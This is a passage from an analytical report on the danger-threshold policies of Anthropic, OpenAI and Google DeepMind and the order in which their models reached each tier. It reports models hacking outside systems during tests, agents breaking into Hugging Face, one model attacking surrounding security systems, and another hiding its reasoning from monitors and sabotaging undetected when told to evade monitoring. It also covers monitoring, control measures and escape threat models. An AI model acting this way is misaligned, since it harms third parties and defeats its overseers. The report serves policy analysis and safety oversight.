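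That score overstates how well the combined rule predicts, because the rule was fitted to six results already known. It would do worse on the full set of 32 milestones, because two visual tasks arrived in 2021, before most of the written ones. Those tasks were grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects and showing a filmed scene from a new angle. Still, the rule is simple enough to write down in advance and test on the milestones that remain open.

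The 18 scales can't yet be used to order this list because they cover only text. They can't rate laundry or a video game, and these two tasks account for eight of the 14 comparisons. Few of the benchmark questions they do cover require much understanding of other people or of physical space. Detailed measurements are better than a single impression of difficulty at predicting what a given model can do, but nobody has yet shown that they predict the order in which abilities arrive.

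## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

AI companies need safeguards for dangerous abilities before those abilities arrive, so they can't wait for a reliable rule about which abilities come first. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy for this, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels of danger and set out safeguards for each. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times.

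### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories take with different microbes. Each level adds safeguards to those of the levels below. The policy covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by an AI model.

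| Level | Dangerous abilities | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (a chess program, or a language model from 2018) | None |
| 2 | Early signs only, such as weapons information too unreliable to use (Claude 2 in 2023) | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for level 3 |
| 3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than from search engines and textbooks, or low-level autonomy | Security against criminal and terrorist groups, and no release until expert testers have tried and failed to get catastrophic help |
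| 4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards.

The autonomy part of level 3 tested basic skills that an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without people. A model reached the threshold by passing at least half of a set of computer tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. It passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. Anthropic listed five tasks and called them placeholders.

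One success in ten attempts is a low bar, since a model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of passing a given task. Anthropic set it low on purpose because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved quickly, and because it wanted a warning before the real danger.

Anthropic scheduled its tests by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed for tests that gave warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning at one test would then still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger at the next. The plan works only if testers can estimate how much more effective compute would make a model dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted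 that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold buffer, and it dropped the figure from the policy.

### What the levels assumed about order

Anthropic offered only an early guess at what would place a model at level 4. A model might qualify if AI had become the biggest threat to national security in a major field such as hacking or bioweapons. It might also qualify if the model could copy itself and survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it, or if stealing the model would massively boost a malicious AI development programme.

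Anthropic didn't want to define level 4 in detail because nobody had built such a system, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist. It called its approach "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define each level, starting with level 4, before training a model at the level below.

This promise assumed that models would advance one level at a time. If a model jumped from level 2 to level 4, Anthropic would have no definition of level 4 and no safeguards ready for it. A model could also be at level 4 in AI research and level 2 in weapons biology, and the policy would then give it a single level that described neither ability.

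Level 3 covered both misuse and autonomy, and either was enough to trigger the safeguards, so grouping them was not a forecast that they would arrive together. But the grouping was convenient only if they arrived at about the same time or needed similar safeguards. If autonomy had come years earlier, Anthropic would have had to protect its models against weapons misuse long before they could help anyone build a weapon.

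Anthropic came closest to a forecast across domains when it explained which dangers it would test for. It focused on those it thought "most likely to arise first", starting with biological weapons.

### Eight revisions

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separate thresholds for different abilities, a mere checkpoint for replication, and a new threshold for AI research |
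| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level, a higher weapons threshold, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No requirement for level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No fixed lists of safeguards for future abilities, and a split between Anthropic's own plans and its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
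| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the trust that helps to govern Anthropic to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Another new definition of the AI research threshold |

Anthropic used the replication test as a trigger for level 3 for just over a year. It writes in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it had decided that these skills, at the level it was testing, didn't call for level 3 safeguards. A model that reached the new checkpoint would only get more tests and lead Anthropic to prepare stronger safeguards sooner.

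In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level in advance, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it adopted stronger safeguards. The same version of the policy did define three abilities beyond level 3: substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme, fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically speeding up the field.

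Version 3.0 stopped using the levels to plan for future models, because Anthropic had found it "overly rigid" to list controls for abilities nobody had yet seen. Instead, a developer should argue convincingly that particular people, such as a well-funded weapons team or its own employees, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic now uses the level numbers only for safeguards that already exist.

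### Level 3 in practice

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it hadn't established that the model could. Treating an ability as having arrived once it can't be ruled out is an even earlier standard than waiting for a first demonstration.

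The higher levels of autonomy had not arrived. According to METR (2025), Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not pass its level 4 autonomy threshold. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, noted that the policy had so far come into force mainly because of the risk of human misuse. Anthropic had therefore been right to start with weapons, although a company is also more likely to find a danger if it looks harder for it.

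The low-level autonomy in the 2023 policy may have arrived at about the same time as the weapons risk. If one success in ten attempts counts as passing a task, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have passed up to two-thirds of METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours. Anthropic's tasks were somewhat longer and on different subjects, so GPT-5 might have fallen a little short of the required half. Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours that December, would probably have met that threshold.

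If so, the original grouping was a decent guess about timing. Anthropic had changed its mind about how dangerous this much autonomy was, not about when it would arrive. It also still worries about replication. Its August 2026 risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and one is an AI copying itself out of the company and running on its own.

The level 3 safeguards also had a large gap in coverage. They include filters that scan conversations for help with weapons, but Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with these filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed this in the August report and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

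### When AI research counts as automated

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more than any other. Under version 2.2, the first step was the ability to fully automate entry-level research. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. Anthropic had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was already taking some of the precautions that the threshold would require.

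Version 3.0 came out two weeks after that ruling. By version 3.4 there was no threshold for entry-level research, only a much harder one. It would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had sped up dramatically, probably because of automation.

A dramatic speed-up means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, which a company would have to achieve in one year, so doubling the productivity of its researchers isn't enough.

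The July revision dealt with a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but help from AI doubled it again. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, because a steady pace might stay steady. The company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

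Measuring the speed-up proved just as difficult. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests had stopped being informative by August because models were scoring close to the maximum.

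The August report, which covered the period to 15 July, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted copy, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but said the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated a roughly twofold speed-up, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.

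On 10 November Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in a technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because version 3.4 counts a doubling whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

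A forecast is an odd basis for declaring that something has arrived, but benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. In an earlier draft of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had already once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. However, outsiders can't check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

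Anthropic's tentative 2023 scale put help with weapons at level 3 and a massive boost to AI research at level 4. If we accept Anthropic's determinations, the two abilities arrived in that order, 18 months apart, but one correctly ordered pair is weak evidence of foresight.

### No threshold for hacking

Cyberattacks had a clear place in the 2023 policy. Expert testers had to cover both weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity before a level 3 release, and Anthropic used AI-led cyberattacks as an example of level 4. Version 3.4 has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds are:

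- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- being trusted with enough access, and being capable enough, to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, including AI

Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for leaving out hacking. It says it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which it now describes as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would have counted as a catastrophe under the 2023 definition but might not under this description. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that hacking isn't catastrophic enough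 by itself, but he finds the omission odd and thinks that in practice Anthropic needs to deal with the risk.

Events in 2026 support him. Anthropic found in a review that its models had hacked real websites in three incidents during a test that unintentionally gave them internet access. Mowshowitz notes that the company discovered this only when problems at OpenAI, which does rate its models for hacking, prompted it to look back. Anthropic described four break-ins to outside systems in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

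Hacking counts indirectly under version 3.4, since a model would probably need it to escape from Anthropic's computers or sabotage another company. This covers attacks the model starts itself, but not help it gives to criminals. Anthropic can restrict such help through its other rules, as it does for many harms outside the policy. But it hasn't said in advance how much hacking ability would call for stronger safeguards, so nobody can check whether models reached that point before or after the other thresholds.

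### Learning from evidence or loosening commitments

Anthropic presents the revisions as lessons from experience, and said version 3.0 was meant to keep what had worked, improve what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). This explanation is convincing for the structure of the levels. The replication test was a placeholder from the start, and the dangers did not arrive in neat groups, so a single number for each model would have hidden differences in their timing. Models' ability to help with weapons triggered safeguards in 2025, while Anthropic forecast that their ability to do AI research would reach its threshold late in 2026.

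The timing of some changes looks worse. Anthropic had promised to define level 4 by the time it activated level 3, but it dropped the promise less than two months before that activation. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the level 3 security standard eight days before the standard took effect. It argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, which a stolen model was less likely to cause. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it at any time in the previous year and a half. Anthropic also removed the threshold for entry-level research soon after finding it hard to rule out that a model had reached it.

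The biggest change was to Anthropic's own commitments, and it had little to do with the order in which abilities arrived. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has made recommendations for the whole industry but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation has "not yet arisen", so it based the change on a prediction about its competitors rather than on evidence about AI.

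Some obligations to delay remain. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it must hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors have strong safeguards for such models, it must match those safeguards. In the more likely case, where the race is close and some competitors lack such safeguards, neither rule applies.

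Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later worked on them at Anthropic. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was to create "forcing functions". If a company has said that an ability is unsafe without a certain safeguard, its staff have a strong reason to get the safeguard ready in time. Anthropic considers this a success of the earlier policy, and it had level 3 safeguards ready to activate when it released Opus 4.

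Anthropic now relies on a published roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself and describes as "not hard commitments". Its deadlines have less force because the company can move them, though it says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. In a 2026 update to the roadmap, Anthropic was already sceptical that isolated computer networks, one of its security ideas, would be feasible within the next year or two. That may be an honest technical judgement, but under the new system outsiders have trouble telling whether Anthropic is making such a judgement or backing away from a goal.

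GovAI cautiously supports Anthropic's change. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, and it values the new roadmaps and risk reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting anything in their place.

Mowshowitz is harsher about the original principle, which was to agree in advance how the company would respond if something happened. He now expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to take precautions with a model that is obviously risky but technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far.

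The declaration of November 2026 is some evidence against his first prediction. Anthropic could have reworded the AI research threshold again or waited for firmer data. Instead, it declared the threshold met nine days before its shares began trading. However, a company selling shares has strong legal reasons to disclose its risks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, used the occasion to publish a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself.

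The declaration also required less of Anthropic than it would have under the 2023 policy. Anthropic now had to pursue its plans for security research, logging and monitoring all its critical AI development, and outside review, but it didn't automatically have to stop anything. It is unclear whether outside review was compulsory, because that rule applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic had declared the threshold met without naming such a model.

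On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 2023 policy would have required steps like these if safeguards had fallen behind, but this time Anthropic took them largely at its own discretion and could choose when to end them.

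## The danger thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first policy on dangerous abilities in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. The policy rated each kind of danger separately, so OpenAI could record that a model had reached a higher tier in hacking than in biological weapons. OpenAI's ratings since then show fairly directly the order in which its models reached each tier. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a policy that relies more on early warnings.

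### OpenAI's grid of 2023

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, dates the framework's first version to 18 December 2023. OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below in every category with safeguards in place, and would continue developing a model only if the score was high or below.

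The critical level described abilities that no system had in 2023. A model at that level in persuasion could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. A model at that level in autonomy could survive and copy itself with little human help, or do AI research entirely by itself.

GPT-4o reached Medium in persuasion in August 2024, o1-preview in weapons that September and o3-mini in autonomy in January 2025. Deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, reached it in cybersecurity in February. Cybersecurity was the last of these categories to reach Medium but the first to reach Critical, so the order at Medium did not predict the order at the higher levels.

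### Three categories and two levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is developing the model, even if it never plans to release it.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
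| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without help, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Matches a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

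In the new version of its framework, OpenAI replaced the autonomy category with self-improvement. It moved self-replication to a list of topics for further research, six months after Anthropic had demoted self-replication to a checkpoint. The new version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets five criteria for tracking a danger: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet them and that it would deal with the problem through other rules, such as its ban on using its models for political campaigning.

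Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thinks no social response could cope with a model at the old critical level. He also argues that such a framework should track dangers long before they become problems. He consulted OpenAI's model o3, and its output included a recommendation to reinstate persuasion, at least as a topic for research.

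Mowshowitz has the stronger case, because a low rating places little burden on a company and would at least show whether the ability was growing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) covered manipulation again in a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. But OpenAI no longer rates persuasion against its High and Critical levels, so its ratings can't show whether persuasion reached either level before or after the other dangers.

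*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, called the new High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical threshold "extremely high". It pointed out that AI might massively help human hackers before it automated anything, which the High definition could miss. A model reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

### OpenAI's ratings by date

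| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Below High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | High | Below High |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High | Critical | Below High |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | High |
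| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | High | Critical | Below High |

The July 2026 ratings come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the September ones from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The November ratings come from the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The categories reached High in the order biology, hacking, self-improvement. A forecast made in the summer of 2026 that they would reach Critical in the same order would have put biology first, but by December only hacking had reached it. The forecast would have been right to place hacking before self-improvement and wrong to place biology before hacking. One of the two pairs that can be compared is therefore correct, which gives a τ of 0.

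Some of this inversion comes from where OpenAI set the thresholds. In biology, High means helping novices create known threats, and Critical means helping experts create new ones. That may be a much bigger step than the one from High to Critical in hacking. The framework doesn't require the tiers to be equally far apart, or High to be equally dangerous in every category.

OpenAI also required different standards of evidence for biology and hacking. It gave ChatGPT agent a High rating in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. More than a year later, it still described GPT-6 Astra's biology rating as precautionary. Astra passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI says that studies of people working in real laboratories could still change its conclusion.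 For hacking, it waited until it believed Astra had actually met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had required equally direct evidence for biology, biology might not have come first.

Astra was much further from Critical in biology. OpenAI set provisional marks on four tests of biological design, and Astra fell short of all of them. On one, predicting how well altered versions of a virus would assemble, it scored 0.528, below the mark of 0.6 and almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found "mixed changes" in the next model instead of a clear jump.

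These tests are indirect, though, because they measure steps that might be useful to a weapons designer. OpenAI chose the marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts. OpenAI was already replacing two older tests. In one of them, a variable in the test environment revealed the number of correct answers, and some versions of the model detected this.

In September, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI still judged it to be below the High threshold for self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, a week after Anthropic had declared its own threshold for AI research met. The two companies define the ability differently, so the close timing may be partly a coincidence.

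### From High to Critical in hacking

OpenAI at first measured hacking ability mostly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) reported that scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The second model was specialised for coding, so not all of the increase was due to general progress. OpenAI said it would plan as if each new model might reach the High threshold.

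OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Cybersecurity had gone from High to Critical in less than seven months, while biology had stayed at High for 17 months by December.

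By September, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag tests because models were scoring close to the maximum. The harder tests showed a large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, and Astra, released eight weeks later:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (solved within four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software similar to OpenAI's own defences | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
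| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attacks with many stages (solved at least once) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Irregular, an AI security company, ran the last two tests. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result little weight because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used another it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

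The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra for safety but weren't allowed to give it ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt its attack. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

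It's debatable whether this evidence meets OpenAI's definition, which requires exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", because it covers only one browser and one operating system. Irregular found serious flaws with Astra's help, including one that let outsiders read and change data in a widely used cloud database, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue that Astra was still at High, but it chose the stricter classification, which is some evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid the threshold.

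Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later supported the rating. In these tests, models try to take over a simulated company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

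The hardest network had no planted weakness, and the models had to do original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. However, nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore stronger evidence that Astra can attack a hardened network when given a general goal than that it could defeat an alert security team.

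The institute reported the second result only in December, but GPT-6 Astra had been available since September, so the models went from the small network to the hardest one in about five months. Hacking probably improved faster than biology because break-ins, like code and proofs, are quick to check, whereas a biology experiment can take weeks.

### A threshold without a safeguard standard

OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for hacking long before any model reached it, but didn't specify what safeguards such a model would need. Its 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause so that the company could work out further protections.

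An accident that didn't involve Astra made the events of August harder to interpret. During a hacking test that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
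| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Published early guidelines for safety cases in training |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards for each stage from research to release |

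According to Fortune, the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make training more secure, so it is unclear whether the threshold alone would have stopped any training. Smaller-scale work continued afterwards under stricter controls, and OpenAI never halted all development of Astra.

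The threshold did change how OpenAI used Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that from 7 August the company monitored all use of Astra with tools, not only training and tests. OpenAI also required work with Astra to be better isolated from the internet, and much of that work was still paused on 18 August because it didn't yet meet the requirement. If a monitor found a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

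For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and gave only selected testers full access to its hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original hacking exercise, and Astra in none.

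Monitoring may be the weaker protection. It covers Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions, but OpenAI found that Astra could control this reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI notes that Astra was following instructions in those tests and otherwise violated safety restrictions less often than Sol did.

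OpenAI thus worked out its safeguards for a Critical model in the four weeks between its first warning and the release. It can argue that the framework was meant to work this way, since it required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Critics can reply that when a company doesn't set its standard in advance, it also decides afterwards whether it has met that standard. OpenAI's system card says an internal advisory group reviewed the safeguards before the company's leaders approved them, but the public has only a summary of that review.

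OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company acknowledged in August that its models were reaching thresholds it had imagined mostly in 2023. In September it was still working on rules for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that each large training run should have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those fields.

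In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review at each step as a model moves from research to use by staff and then by the public. By then, OpenAI could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra that week still used the three categories and two levels from April 2025, so the second version of the framework seems to have still applied while OpenAI wrote the third.

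The new approach depends less on thresholds. The two pauses came after models had gained access to systems they weren't supposed to reach, not after tests had shown a new level of ability. A safety case for a training run has to cover what the model can do, how it behaves, and how well the company contains it.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The first version, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Some domains had more than one level. In machine-learning research, for example, a model reached the lower level if it could significantly speed up work at a leading laboratory, and the higher level if it could automate the whole process at a fraction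 of the cost of human labour.

Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests to identify models before they reach a critical level. The tests have an alert threshold below that level, and a model that passes the threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. Anthropic's compute interval was a fourfold increase.

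The second version, from February 2025, dropped the autonomy level, which covered a model renting computers and running copies of itself. It added a section on deceptive alignment instead, with levels for how well a model could reason about undermining human control. All three companies removed self-replication as a main trigger for safeguards between October 2024 and April 2025.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation in the third version of its framework, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind thus thought the danger could be defined and tested well enough to include, which weakens OpenAI's case for leaving it out. The third version also extended safety-case reviews to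 large internal deployments of models that reach the advanced levels in machine-learning research.

Google DeepMind's models passed the alert threshold for hacking first. The company reported in the first half of 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the threshold for helping people with high-impact cyberattacks, but not the critical level. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think passed the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and the company added safeguards as a precaution. Gemini 3 Pro passed the hacking alert threshold again in November 2025, still without reaching the critical level.

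Google DeepMind's alerts came in the opposite order from OpenAI's High ratings, which covered biology about seven months before hacking. The two companies' models had broadly similar abilities in 2025, so most of the difference probably comes from the thresholds and tests. An alert is also a weaker claim than a High rating, because it means only that a model may be approaching a threshold.

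## What the record means for tiered danger thresholds

AI companies use danger tiers to decide what to do once a model has a certain ability, so their policies look less like forecasts than Moravec's generations or DARPA's charts did. But a company that prepares for its tiers one at a time may still be relying on four assumptions:

- A model that reaches a higher tier also has the abilities described in the tiers below it.
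- Different dangers reach the same tier at about the same time.
- Enough time passes between two tiers to build the safeguards for the higher one.
- Models pass easy tests of a dangerous ability before hard ones.

### How the assumptions have held up

A higher tier is certain to include the lower one only if its definition requires it, as in AI 2027, where a superhuman researcher must also be a superhuman coder. Driverless taxis reached level 4 without solving the handover problem that makes level 3 hard. Models could also reach OpenAI's biology tiers out of order. A model might help experts design something new, as the Critical tier describes, and still be poor at guiding a beginner through laboratory work. A company can protect itself fairly cheaply by testing every model for every tier and adding each tier's safeguards to those below, as biosafety levels do, so that a model that skips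 a tier still gets that tier's safeguards.

The assumption that dangers arrive together has been the least accurate. OpenAI's models reached the High level in biology 16 months before they reached it in self-improvement, and they have reached Critical only in hacking. Some of this spread comes from where OpenAI set its thresholds, but a company that gives each model a single level will still misjudge at least one danger.

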